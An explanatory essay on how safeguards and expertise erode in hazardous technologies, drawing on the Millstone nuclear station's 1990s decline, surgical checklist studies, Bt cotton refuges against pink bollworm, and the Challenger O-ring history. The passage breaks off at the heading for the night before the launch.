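# How Safe Technologies Become Dangerous When Safeguards and Expertise Lapse

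## The argument, and a nuclear plant that declined

Some hazardous technologies have a good safety record because skilled people run them under strict rules, with backup equipment and frequent checks. People have long worried that this care does not last. After years without an accident, the checks start to look unnecessary, owners cut budgets, experienced staff retire, and the chance of a serious accident can rise again while the record still looks good. This worry draws on decades of research into industrial disasters. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) traces that research from Barry Turner, who found that organisations routinely overlook the early signs of a disaster, through Charles Perrow, who thought catastrophe inevitable in some complex systems, to Diane Vaughan and Sidney Dekker, who described how organisations move towards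 danger in small steps.

The Millstone nuclear station in Connecticut declined in this way in the 1990s. The decline ended in a shutdown rather than an accident, and people who studied it closely still disagree about the cause.

### Millstone

Millstone stands on Long Island Sound, about three miles from New London. Its owner, Northeast Utilities, ran three reactors there, the oldest dating from 1971 and the newest licensed in 1986. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the company's nuclear arm had once been "one of the industry's leading operators".

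In June 1991 senior officials at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors, noted that performance at all three Millstone units had been falling for two years. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Nuclear Regulation* (1997) that Unit 2 had reported about seven failures of key safety systems a year from 1989 on, against an industry average of about three. A former NRC inspector at the site told the auditors that over several years he had seen maintenance backlogs grow and violations increase while managers responded less and less to the regulator. Nuclear advisers divide declines like this into five stages.

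In January 1996 the NRC put all three Millstone units on its Watch List of plants that needed closer attention. Unit 1 was already idle. Callan (1998) told the commissioners in *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3* that the company had stopped it for refuelling in November 1995, and that NRC investigators had then found signs that its refuelling practices did not match the plant's safety documents. The company shut Unit 2 on 20 February 1996 and Unit 3 on 30 March, each time because engineers could no longer count on a safety system. That June the NRC moved the station into a category of plants that cannot restart without a Commission vote.

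By May 1998, Unit 1 had been shut down for more than 29 months and the other two units for about 26, according to the NRC's *Briefing on Selected Issues Related to Proposed Restart of Millstone Unit 3* (1998). The owner eventually gave up on Unit 1 for economic reasons. At Units 2 and 3, just bringing the plant and its design documents back into agreement took 300 people at each unit two years and cost more than $500 million, Nuclear Engineering International reported.

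### What was wrong with the plant

Four terms help describe the station's condition. A safeguard is any equipment, rule or check meant to prevent an accident or limit its harm, such as a smoke alarm in a house. Most hazardous systems have several safeguards, and each is a layer of protection if all of them must fail before anyone gets hurt. A kitchen fire, for example, has to get past the alarm, the extinguisher and the closed door. A latent fault is one that goes unnoticed until the safeguard is needed or tested, such as a flat battery in the alarm. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as a pan fire that burns out by itself.

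Unit 2's high-pressure injection system, which pumps cooling water into the reactor in an emergency, had a latent fault that did not affect normal operation. In one mode the system draws water from a sump, and engineers realised that debris could plug the valves that control the flow. Callan noted that the company had to declare both trains of the system inoperable, so the backup could not be relied on either. The NRC also cited Millstone for a second emergency cooling system whose flow had "for a considerable period" been lower than the figure used in the accident analysis.

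Cooper, a Nebraska plant in the same GAO review, had a fault that may have been much older. For twenty years its operators did not run the tests the NRC required on a system meant to prevent radioactive leaks. When they ran them in 1994, the leak rate was three times the limit.

Millstone had a near miss in 1993. Workers found a leaking valve at Unit 2 and tried about thirty times over 74 days to repair it while the plant ran, to avoid stopping the reactor. The attempts made the leak worse until the company had to shut the unit down. GAO noted that the reactor could have lost coolant if the valve had given way. The NRC fined the company $237,500 and called management's conduct egregious. But the NRC's own inspectors had known about the repairs while they were under way, and the senior inspector on site had recommended a shutdown before his regional managers overruled him.

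The NRC reasoned that a plant with so many duplicate systems was safe even when some of them did not work, and the auditors concluded that this confidence led it to tolerate faults for years. A senior NRC official told them that Unit 2 had been operating safely up to the shutdown. He may have been right, but nobody can test the claim because no accident happened.

### Two explanations

The economists MacAvoy and Rosenthal explain what happened at Millstone in financial terms. Their 2001 Yale working paper, *The Strategic Destruction of Northeast Utilities*, argues that the company adopted a low-cost strategy in the mid-1980s, when management consultants were widely recommending it, and kept to it for a decade despite resistance from employees, regulators and the public. Their later book, *Corporate Profit and Nuclear Safety*, describes earnings, share price and executive pay improving for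 a while as failures at the plants became more severe. The risk that the NRC would close the station grew each year. On their reading, managers could accept that risk because most of the loss would fall on shareholders, customers and the public.

In September 1996, Northeast Utilities hired Bruce Kenyon, who had worked for the company earlier in his career, to run the recovery. He disagreed with the theory that cost-cutting drove the decline, telling Nuclear Engineering International, "This was not true in the Millstone case." He said the station's resources were in line with the rest of the industry, but the company spent them inefficiently.

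At a hearing in January 1997, he had told the commissioners that he thought the fundamental problem was leadership (NRC, 1997). Managers, he said, had stopped comparing Millstone with other plants and had settled for the regulatory minimum, which an organisation that aims no higher will sooner or later miss. Unit directors did not control the engineers they needed, so nobody below the top of the company was really accountable for anything. Managers never saw that they were causing the problems, and they responded to each one with more paperwork, which slowed the work and lengthened the backlog.

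The company's internal inquiries mostly support his view. One team, whose findings appear in NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (1996), blamed weak leadership, low standards and poor management skills. Other internal reviews going back to 1991 had found that managers tended to punish employees who raised safety concerns. Staff instead took an average of 42 complaints a year to the regulator. A tight budget alone seems unlikely to explain this.

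Some of the evidence conflicts with Kenyon's flat denial. An independent auditor working for the state of Connecticut, whose findings GAO reported, traced the station's condition to decisions in the late 1980s, when managers, worried about future competition, chose to "manage close to the regulatory margin", put off maintenance and let the backlog grow. Kenyon described nearly the same thing as settling for regulatory minimums, but the auditor also identified a motive. The company's own self-assessment named too much emphasis on cost containment as a primary cause of the poor performance of 1990 and 1991, and a consultant found that its bonus plans rewarded cost and output more than safety. Average spending does not rule out damaging cuts either, because a company can cut from a high level down to the average, or spend an average sum on the wrong things.

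Barkett and colleagues distinguish two ways scholars explain organisational failure. In one, an "amoral calculator" knowingly weighs the gains from breaking a safety norm against the risk and goes ahead. In the other, sincere people come to see a departure from the norm as normal because nothing has gone wrong so far. The managers MacAvoy and Rosenthal describe resemble the calculator. Kenyon's managers fit neither explanation well, since he thought they were bad at the job.

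The wider argument depends heavily on which explanation is right. If cost pressure did the damage, other owners under similar pressure should decline in similar ways, but if Northeast Utilities merely had poor leaders for a decade, Millstone is mostly a story about one company. The evidence suggests that both contributed. Concern about cost set the company's direction in the late 1980s, and weak management then let the backlog persist long after people inside the company had described the problem in writing.

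### The argument in five premises

Stated generally, the argument has five premises, and different evidence would count against each.

1. Safety comes from design plus continuing care. A good design reduces the hazard, but people have to go on inspecting, testing, repairing and practising. The premise is false of any technology that stays just as safe when its operators cut back on all of that. Practice mattered at Millstone: when operators began heating up Unit 3 in 1998 after two years idle, they mishandled about five events, and Kenyon told the NRC that they were "rusty".

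2. Operators earn the early record while care is high. The good figures come from years of close attention, and later users inherit the figures without necessarily inheriting the attention. Evidence that the first operators were no more careful than their successors would refute this. So would evidence that the technology had run for too few hours for a clean record to mean much.

3. Care falls for systematic reasons. The candidates include the uneventful record itself, the loss of experienced people, and production pressure, the pull of output, cost and deadlines against safety. A study of many operators over decades that found care steady or rising in most of them would refute the premise. One decline such as Millstone's cannot establish it.

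4. Harm may rise slowly and then sharply. While several layers of protection still work, losing one hardly changes the number of accidents, and losing the last one changes it a great deal. The premise fails where accidents increase in step with each cut in care, early enough for operators to notice and reverse course.

5. In some cases nobody can undo the harm. For a particular technology, critics can refute this by showing that time and money would repair the damage from its worst credible failure. Millstone's decline was repairable in this sense, at a price.

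The last two premises contain a "may" and a "some", so a single example can satisfy them, and they are not very informative until someone applies them to a particular technology. Millstone provides little evidence about either premise, because the plant shut down before any serious harm occurred. It does provide evidence of how care declined and how long the decline took.

The premise that care falls systematically is the easiest to test, and the evidence from the American nuclear industry is mixed. Average safety indicators improved from 1989, according to GAO, but 37 per cent of the country's plants spent some time on the Watch List over eleven years. Around 2000, about half of the plants moved from price-regulated utilities to companies that sold power at market prices. Many people expected the new owners to cut corners. Hausman (2014) compared the two groups of plants and found that those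 under the new owners had, if anything, fewer malfunctions, fires and serious enforcement actions. That improvement is doubtful, because *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, a critique of this line of research, corrected several problems with the data on emergency shutdowns and found a much smaller effect, which was no longer significant when 2008 and 2009 were excluded. Neither Hausman nor the critique reports that safety got worse.

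Hausman's explanation is that a running reactor earns large profits that stop during an outage, so an owner exposed to the market has good reason to avoid trouble. She adds that this depends on a regulator willing to close unsafe plants, that it may not hold at a plant near the end of its life, and that small incidents measure the risk of a catastrophe only indirectly. Together with MacAvoy and Rosenthal's account, in which managers lost little when the reactors stopped, her result suggests a narrower premise, that cost pressure may erode care mainly where the people making the cuts do not bear the losses from a shutdown.

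### Other kinds of technological risk

Technologies that were dangerous from the start don't fit the pattern. Cars polluted heavily from the beginning, and regulators made them cleaner after millions were on the road. Chernobyl largely belongs in this group too. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the 1986 disaster to a dangerous design, untrained operators, reckless operation and a bad emergency response.

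Wear is also different from lapsed care, though the two are hard to separate in practice. Metal thins and seals harden however careful the staff are. In 1995 a pipe at Millstone's Unit 2 ruptured because corrosion and erosion had thinned its wall. The thinning was wear, but finding a thin pipe before it bursts takes careful inspection. Age cannot explain all of Millstone's problems, since Unit 3 was only about ten years old. In *Initial Results of Millstone 3 Recovery Activities*, Feigenbaum (1996), the company's chief nuclear officer at the time, credited the unit's newness with preventing significant deterioration. But he also sent the NRC a list of 1,187 documents recording discrepancies in the unit's design or configuration. The company judged that it had to resolve 597 of them before restart.

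When safeguards and expertise lapse, an accident can happen without anyone wanting one, whereas deliberate misuse requires someone who means to do harm, or at least to use the technology for something its makers never intended. The two can overlap, since faking a test is deliberate and also disables a safeguard. Northeast Utilities later pleaded guilty to violations of the law, and prosecutors said it had wilfully diluted chlorine test samples with ocean water, according to Providence Business News' *Northeast Utilities admits violations, promises reforms*.

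The British scholar David Collingridge described the most closely related problem. Early in a technology's life, society could control it fairly easily but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, businesses and institutions depend on the technology and resist control. Collingridge's dilemma is about getting safeguards in place at all, while the argument here is about whether people will maintain safeguards they have already built against a known danger.

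*Social Control of Technological Risks* gives a reason to think that precautions will often last. Civil aviation and nuclear power have done much better than critics in the 1970s expected, which the paper attributes to precautions built into equipment, procedures and training at a fairly small number of competent organisations. Such precautions should depend less on anyone's continuing enthusiasm. On paper, Northeast Utilities had them, with a quality assessment section, a review board and an independent safety engineering group. According to Feigenbaum, none of these groups alerted management to the pattern of errors in Unit 1's safety documents. The quality section had never checked its own work against the programme it was meant to enforce, and the investigators thought that management might not have acted even if it had done so.

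## Early results that depend on unusual care

The second premise is that a technology's good early record is partly due to the care of its first users. This is hard to test because equipment usually changes along with its users. A fair test needs a technology that stays nearly the same while the care around it varies. A checklist for surgical teams and a cotton plant that kills one of its pests both come close.

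### The checklist pilot

The World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist has 19 items, which the surgical team goes through aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first incision, and before the patient leaves the operating room. Team members confirm the patient's identity and the operation, ask about allergies and likely blood loss, introduce themselves by name and role, check that any antibiotics were given within the past hour, and count sponges and needles at the end.

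In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested the checklist at eight hospitals, including ones in Seattle, London, Manila and Ifakara, in rural Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards, in the same operating rooms and within a single year. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the share of patients with a major complication fell from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent.

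The hospitals received a good deal of help along with the list. Each had a local researcher leading the project, the backing of its administrators, and a full-time data collector with no clinical duties. The organisers told each site where its existing practice was weak, sent a training video, held a teleconference and visited in person. The project covered one to four operating rooms in each hospital, including the Manila hospital, which had 39.

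The list seems to have worked in different ways at different hospitals. At one of the poorer sites, the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 30 to 96 per cent, and wound infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 per cent. The listed steps probably account for much of that. At one of the richer sites, teams already carried out all six tracked steps for 94 per cent of patients, and that figure did not change, but complications still fell from 11.6 to 7.0 per cent.

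Better teamwork may explain the second result, since the checklist also called for introductions and briefings, whose effects the researchers could not measure. Another possible explanation is the Hawthorne effect, the tendency of people to do better when they know they are being studied. Haynes and colleagues found that the improvement held whether or not an observer was in the room, but they acknowledged that they could not separate this effect from the others. Because they compared outcomes before and after hospitals adopted the whole package, their study cannot show how much of the improvement a hospital would get from the list alone.

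### Ontario under routine conditions

The Canadian province of Ontario came close to trying that. From July 2010 its health ministry made hospitals publish how often they used a surgical checklist, and hospitals adopted one in a rush, 37 of them in a single month. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals over three months before adoption and three months after. The adjusted risk of death went from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and the risk of complications from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent. Neither change was statistically significant.

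If deaths had fallen by 47 per cent, as they did in the pilot, about 350 fewer patients would have died in the second period. The measured difference was about 64 deaths, which could be due to chance. The data are compatible with a fall in deaths of up to about a fifth, or with a very slight rise, but not with a fall of close to half.

One explanation is that many teams did not properly use the list. Ontario's hospitals reported using it in at least 98 per cent of operations after June 2010, but these figures were self-reported. The province required no formal team training, and nearly all the hospitals ran educational programmes without a standard curriculum. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* describes doubts about the figures from Lucian Leape, a Harvard patient-safety specialist who wrote the editorial published with the study. When a team ticks the checklist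 without stopping to talk, it creates a latent fault that a compliance rate of 99 per cent would hide.

Urbach and colleagues point to a Dutch hospital where the checklist was mandatory but staff fully completed it in only 39 per cent of operations. Deaths fell steeply among patients whose teams completed all of it, but did not fall among those whose teams completed part or none of it. Much of that difference is probably spurious, because teams are more likely to skip a checklist in an emergency, when the patient is already in more danger.

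The other main explanation is that the pilot overstated the benefit. Its hospitals knew they were in a study, and hospitals that improve are more likely to publish their results than those that don't. Urbach and colleagues also used the date of adoption as a stand-in for enthusiasm and found that early adopters did no better than late ones. The date is a crude measure of how seriously a surgical team takes a checklist, but this result counts against the idea that care made the difference.

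The patients also differed. About 61 per cent of the Ontario operations were day surgery, against fewer than 10 per cent in the pilot, and Ontario's death rate before the checklist was already lower than the pilot's rate after it. In the pilot's four high-income hospitals, deaths fell from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. The fair comparison for deaths is therefore between this modest, uncertain improvement and a smaller, uncertain one in Ontario. The difference in complications is harder to explain this way. Complications fell by almost a third in those four hospitals and hardly at all in Ontario, although the Ontario team had to count them from administrative records, which miss many.

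### Adoption with support

South Carolina tried to give ordinary hospitals some of the help the pilot sites had received. It invited every hospital in the state to join a voluntary programme of twelve steps. According to Harvard, whose researchers helped run it, hospitals adapted the list to local needs, tested it on a small scale, and then observed and coached teams as they used it.

Fourteen hospitals had finished the programme by the end of 2013. *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (2017), another study led by Haynes, compared them with the state's 44 other hospitals. Death rates in the two groups had followed similar trends before the programme began. Between 2010 and 2013, the death rate within 30 days of inpatient surgery fell from 3.38 to 2.84 per cent at the hospitals that finished and rose from 3.50 to 3.71 per cent at the others. The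 researchers put the difference between the groups at 22 per cent.

A comparison group makes this design stronger than the pilot's, because anything that improved surgery across the state should have helped both groups. But more than a quarter of the gap comes from a small rise at the other hospitals, which was not significant. The hospitals also chose whether to join and whether to finish. According to Cardiovascular Business, the researchers acknowledged that unmeasured differences had probably left the finishers "primed for improvement". A hospital with the staff and determination to complete twelve steps may have been about to improve anyway. That weakens the case for the checklist but hardly the case for care, since determined staff are a large part of care.

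Surgical mortality also fell in Scotland after its hospitals adopted the checklist with national support. When a whole country takes part, researchers have no hospitals without the checklist for comparison, so it is hard to tell the checklist's effect from that of other improvements made in the same years.

Even with support, the checklist may not reduce deaths. In one of the 25 studies reviewed in *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, an American hospital combined the list with team training, monitoring and coaching. Wound infections after bowel surgery halved, but the overall death rate was 0.9 per cent before and 1.0 per cent after. González Mariño (2024), in *Safety of surgery*, examined three analyses that pool the checklist research. All three found fewer deaths and complications with the list, but most of the studies they pooled were observational. Using AMSTAR 2,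 a tool for judging the quality of such reviews, he rated overall confidence in their results "critically low".

When the South Carolina results came out, Atul Gawande, the surgeon who helped design the checklist, said it will not save lives if teams treat it "as just ticking a box" (Medical Xpress, 2017). He has an interest in that explanation, because it attributes failures to how teams use the list rather than to the list itself. But it fits the evidence fairly well. The large benefits have mostly appeared where someone trained the teams and watched what they did, and the largest study of routine use found little or no benefit. The studies cannot show how much of the benefit comes from the list, the training or the attention, because no hospital in them got the training and attention without the list.

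### Cotton that kills its pest

The evidence from agriculture is clearer, partly because insects don't change their behavior when they are being studied. The pink bollworm is a moth whose larvae feed on the seeds inside cotton bolls, where sprays and predators hardly reach them. In the 1990s seed companies began selling cotton with a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*, or Bt. The plant makes a protein that kills the larvae and is harmless to people and most other animals. *Molecular Genetic Basis of Lab- and Field-Selected Bt Resistance in Pink Bollworm* (Fabrick, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that by 2019 farmers in 18 countries were growing Bt cotton on 25 million hectares.

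Insects could evolve resistance to Bt cotton, and in 1997 modellers predicted that this could happen in as little as three years. As a safeguard, farmers plant a refuge, a patch of ordinary cotton in or near the Bt cotton that they leave for the pest to eat.

A refuge works because of how the insects inherit resistance. In the simplest case, resistance depends on one gene with two versions, *r* (resistant) and *s* (susceptible), and each insect gets one copy from each parent. Resistance to Cry1Ac, the first Bt protein in cotton, is recessive in the pink bollworm, so a larva survives on Bt cotton only if both its copies are *r*. A larva with one *r* and one *s* is a carrier and dies on Bt cotton.

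Suppose that one copy in a thousand of a gene is *r*, the resistant version, and that a larva needs two copies of *r* to survive on Bt cotton. The chance of having two is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, while about one larva in 500 carries a single copy. In a district where every field is Bt cotton, about 100 out of 100 million larvae survive. These survivors are all resistant and can mate only with one another, so all their offspring are resistant too, and the cotton loses its protection in one generation.

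If 5 per cent of the district's cotton is ordinary, 95 million larvae feed on Bt cotton and about 95 survive. The other 5 million feed in the refuge. Ignoring other causes of death, they all survive, and about 5 of them are resistant and 10,000 are carriers. When the adult moths emerge and mix, susceptible moths outnumber resistant ones by tens of thousands to one, so a resistant moth from the Bt fields almost certainly mates with a moth that has no *r*. Their offspring are all carriers, and any that hatch on Bt cotton die.

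The frequency of *r* still rises, but very slowly. If *q* is its frequency now and *f* is the refuge's share of the cotton, the frequency in the next generation is

*q′* = [*fq* + (1 − *f*)*q*²] / [*f* + (1 − *f*)*q*²].

Starting from 0.001, and allowing the five generations a year that the insect manages in Arizona, the formula gives these results:

| Ordinary cotton | Frequency of *r* after one generation | Generations until *r* passes one half | Years |
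|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | Less than 1 |
| 1% | 0.001099 | 15 | 3 |
| 5% | 0.001019 | 59 | 12 |
| 20% | 0.001004 | 258 | 52 |

Real insects differ from this model. Resistant larvae often do worse than others on ordinary cotton, which slows the spread of resistance further. Moths also do not mix evenly, so a refuge on the far side of the district helps less than one beside the field. Still, the table gives an idea of how much resistance depends on a strip of unprofitable plants. With a 5 per cent refuge, *r* stays below one copy in a hundred for nearly ten of the twelve years, and during that time a farmer walking the fields would see no sign of it.

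### Arizona and India

Arizona's farmers began planting Bt cotton in 1996. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required a refuge of ordinary cotton equal to at least 5 per cent of each Bt field's area. According to *A Primer for Using Transgenic Insecticidal Cotton in Developing Countries*, many farmers planted the refuge inside the field, with one row of ordinary cotton for every six to ten rows of Bt cotton, and compliance ranged from 70 to 100 per cent of fields across the state's regions. Ordinary cotton made up more than a quarter of Arizona's crop every year until 2005, well above the minimum. The pest did not become resistant, although it could have. In laboratories, researchers bred American strains that could withstand more than 200 times the normal lethal dose.

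In 2006 the EPA let Arizona's farmers stop planting refuges because releases of sterile moths were replacing them as the safeguard against resistance. Like refuges, the releases relied on outnumbering resistant moths. If sterile moths greatly outnumber wild ones, a resistant survivor will probably mate with a sterile partner and leave no offspring. *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Bt Crops* (Tabashnik, 2025) reports that the programme released 11.4 billion sterile moths in Arizona between 2006 and 2014. Releases took place two or three times a week from April to October, and their density over ordinary cotton was ten times that over Bt cotton. From 2010 to 2018 inspectors opened 86,413 bolls of ordinary cotton and found no larvae. In 2018 the Department of Agriculture declared the insect eradicated from the cotton-growing areas of the continental United States.

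India approved Bt cotton in 2002 and required refuges too. Fabrick and colleagues write that the rule called for ordinary cotton on at least 20 per cent of the cotton area, several times Arizona's minimum, and that farmers mostly did not comply. Researchers found the first resistant population in a 2008 sample from the western state of Gujarat. Killing half of these larvae took 42 to 47 times as much Cry1Ac as killing half of a susceptible group. *Increased Frequency of Pink Bollworm Resistance to Bt Toxin Cry1Ac in China* reports that nobody made major changes in response, and that in 2009 four districts of Gujarat had unusually large numbers of the insect on Bt cotton. By 2010 researchers had found resistance in two neighbouring states.

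Seed companies had meanwhile introduced cotton with a second protein, Cry2Ab, in 2006. Insects resistant to the first protein have little or no resistance to the second, so the plant now had two safeguards. By 2015 the pest had widespread resistance to both. The second protein depended on the same neglected refuges as the first, so the lack of refuges was a common-cause failure, a single cause that disables several safeguards at once.

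India has not recovered. Its farmers still grew Bt cotton on 94 per cent of their cotton land in 2019, partly because it still works against another major pest and partly, perhaps, because ordinary seed is hard to find. *Sustainable agriculture and GM crops* presents farm data from the southern district of Ballari that show massive losses to pink bollworm in the second decade of use. Tabashnik's January 2025 summary still lists India's pink bollworm as resistant to both proteins, whereas the United States has had more than 28 years without resistance. He told Courthouse News that the pest, the crop and the Bt proteins were the same in both countries.

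### What else differed

The two countries differed in several other ways, some of which would have sped up resistance in India even if farmers had planted every refuge.

Indian farmers mostly grow Bt cotton as hybrids. If only one parent of a hybrid carried the Bt gene, every plant makes the protein, but about a quarter of the seeds in its bolls don't inherit the gene. A larva that moves between seeds might then take in a diluted dose, which could let some carriers of a resistance gene survive. The refuge calculation depends on those carriers dying.

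A longer cotton season also gives the pest time for more generations, and each extra generation on Bt cotton is another round of selection. *Evidence for population expansion of Cotton pink bollworm Pectinophora gossypiella* notes that the resistant insect infests cotton late in the season in central and southern India. Specialists now want Indian farmers to shorten the season and destroy crop residues, measures that *Global Patterns of Resistance to Bt Crops Highlighting Pink Bollworm* (2019) calls essential. Farmers in western India had also planted unapproved Bt seed for several years before 2002. The first resistant sample came from there, so the pest in that region probably had more than the official six years to adapt.

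These factors are unlikely to explain everything. Fabrick and colleagues compared the genetics of resistance in the United States, China and India and found that much the same genes were involved in all three, and that resistance to Cry1Ac was generally recessive. They concluded that the outcomes differed because of management rather than anything genetically unusual about the Indian insects. Another cotton pest, *Helicoverpa armigera*, has not developed practical resistance in India, although it is exposed to the same hybrid plants, grown by the same farmers. It also eats many other crops and wild plants, which may serve as refuges even when farmers plant none for that purpose.

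China is an even more useful comparison because its cotton farmers are also millions of smallholders, and its government never required refuges. In the Yangtze valley, ordinary cotton had fallen to about 13 per cent of the crop by 2007 to 2009, and tests from 2008 to 2010 found a small rise in resistance. Farmers then began sowing second-generation seed from crosses between Bt and ordinary cotton. This seed was cheaper and gave better yields. About a quarter of the plants grown from it lack the Bt gene, so farmers unintentionally created refuges within their fields, and the pest became susceptible again between 2011 and 2015.

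In China, refuges protected the crop whether farmers planted them out of diligence or to save money on seed, so a safeguard doesn't always depend on care. Care is a fragile way to keep a safeguard in place when the person who maintains it gets little of the benefit. An Indian farmer who planted a refuge, for example, gave up part of a harvest to protect the whole district's cotton. The American reactor data suggest a similar condition, since owners who bore the cost of a shutdown seemed, if anything, to run their plants better.

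American farming has not been uniformly careful either. The United States allowed refuges as small as 4 per cent, and by 2002 the corn earworm, *Helicoverpa zea*, was resistant to Cry1Ac there. Growers then planted the old one-protein cotton alongside the new two-protein cotton for eight years, which gave the insects a chance to overcome the proteins one at a time, and the earworm became resistant to both. Australia required refuges of 70 per cent for its one-protein cotton and switched to two-protein cotton without a period of growing both. Its two related pests were still susceptible to both proteins when growers moved to a three-protein cotton in 2016. The species differ, so the comparison is looser than the one between Arizona and India, but in both countries Cry1Ac alone killed these insects less reliably than it kills pink bollworm, which made a large refuge more important. Courthouse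 News reported that the EPA has nevertheless reduced its refuge requirements.

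## How an uneventful record loosens safeguards

People who run hazardous equipment tend to treat years without an accident as evidence that it is safe, and they are partly right, because a very dangerous machine would probably have failed by now. But a clean record rules out less risk than most people expect, and an organisation that relies on it too heavily may drop a safeguard it still needs. NASA's space shuttle is the best-known example of this.

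### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose that a rocket has the same chance *p* of disaster on every flight, and that one flight does not affect the next. The chance of *n* flights in a row without a disaster is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly rule out any value of *p* that would have given the observed record less than a 5 per cent chance of happening. The largest value they cannot rule out solves

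(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. After 100 flights without a disaster, for example, the risk could still be as high as 3 per cent per flight.

By January 1986 the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. The shortcut gives an upper limit of 12.5 per cent for the risk per flight and the exact formula gives 11.7 per cent, so the record alone could not rule out a disaster on every eighth or ninth flight. The true risk may have been much lower, but the record gave little indication of how much. A shuttle with a 1 in 100 chance of disaster on each flight would get through 24 flights 79 per cent of the time, and one with a 1 in 25 chance would do so 38 per cent of the time. To show that the risk was below 1 in 1,000, NASA would have needed about 3,000 flights without a disaster.

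The calculation also assumes that nothing important changes. If a factory inspects its wiring every month and has had no fire in ten years, its record provides some evidence about the risk of fire with monthly inspections, but very little about the risk with yearly ones. Even a long safety record is therefore a weak argument for cutting the precautions that went into it.

Near misses provide more information than a count of disasters, but people can read them in two ways. When one layer of protection fails and the next one holds, it is true both that the system worked and that only one layer was left. It is reasonable to be reassured if the remaining layer would hold nearly every time, but if it held by luck, the event is a warning. The outcome looks the same in both cases, so someone has to find out how strong that layer is.

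### The shuttle's seals

Two large solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle. Each had four steel cases stacked on top of one another, and workers assembled the three joints between them, called field joints, at the launch site. A primary and a backup rubber O-ring sealed each joint, with putty in front to shield them from heat. Morton Thiokol built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the contract.

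Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, chaired by William Rogers, traced the loss to the destruction of the seals in the lowest field joint of the right booster.

Engineers had discovered a design fault in the joint nine years earlier. In a 1977 test, Thiokol filled a booster case with water under high pressure and found that the two sides of the joint bent apart instead of pressing together, which widened the gap just when the rubber rings had to seal it. Thiokol did not think this would cause significant problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". He also drafted a memo, which his branch chief signed in January 1978, warning of hot gas leaks and "resulting catastrophic failure". A second, stronger memo followed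 a year later, and the Commission could not find a reply to it.

In December 1982 Marshall's managers accepted that the backup ring might not seal once pressure had opened the joint. They reclassified the joint as a single point of failure, meaning that the loss of one seal could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. NASA's rules required a backup for such a part, so an official at headquarters signed a waiver in March 1983, a week before the next launch. Several managers later testified that they had still expected the backup to work in nearly every case, so the people deciding whether to fly were relying on a second seal despite the reclassification.

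### How NASA came to accept damage

The designers of the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters had not expected hot gas to touch the O-rings that sealed the joints. On the second flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned away 0.053 inches of a primary ring, the deepest erosion ever found on a primary ring in a recovered field joint. Nobody raised it at the formal review before the next flight. Over the next four years, NASA and Thiokol repeatedly widened the range of damage they considered acceptable.

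| Flight | What inspectors found | What managers then accepted |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Erosion of a primary ring | Flying again without discussing it at the review |
| February 1984 | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Erosion up to a calculated maximum of 0.090 inches |
| January 1985 | Soot beyond the primary ring in two field joints, and heat damage to a backup ring | Some gas getting past the primary ring, because exposure was brief and there was a backup |
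| April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint that had never sealed, and an eroded backup ring | Flying with a stricter leak check and a fresh waiver each time |

The managers supported the 0.090-inch limit with a laboratory test in which Thiokol cut 0.095 inches out of a ring and it still sealed at a pressure well above that of a running booster. That left a margin of only about 5 per cent, although a later test with a deeper cut widened it. But the calculated maximum of 0.090 inches assumed that the primary ring would seal. When inspectors took apart the booster from the April 1985 flight, they found a primary ring that had not sealed and had lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice that maximum.

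Part of the damage came from a safety check. Before each flight, technicians pumped air into the space between the two rings to see whether they leaked. This was a proof test, meant to reveal latent faults in a safeguard. At low pressure the putty could hide a bad ring, so the programme raised the pressure in stages. The higher pressure blew holes in the putty, and during launch those holes focused jets of hot gas on the rubber. As the test pressure went up, the share of flights with nozzle-joint damage rose from 12 to 56 per cent and then to 88 per cent. Witnesses from NASA and Thiokol said they had known the test could cause this.

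The space shuttle's first 24 flights ended without disaster, but inspectors found damage or signs of heat on the O-ring seals after 14 of them. This was evidence that hot gas had reached seals it was never supposed to touch. It became more frequent, rising from two of the first nine flights to twelve of the next fifteen.

The clean record was also weak evidence about the backup rings, because they had hardly been tested in flight. The Commission's list of damage shows gas getting past the primary ring in only four field joints, on two flights. Even if each counts as a test that the backup passed, the upper limit on its chance of failing is still 53 per cent after four passes. But the backups probably faced an easier test, since Thiokol's engineers thought only a puff of gas had got through.

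In July 1985 Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, placed a launch constraint on the problem, so each flight needed a reason to go ahead. He then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. In December, Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had long been open, and Thiokol asked for this one to be closed while a team was still working on a repair. When Rogers asked the Thiokol engineer Brian Russell why, he said, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before Challenger's launch, Marshall staff marked the problem as closed, which Mulloy later called an error.

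### The night before the launch

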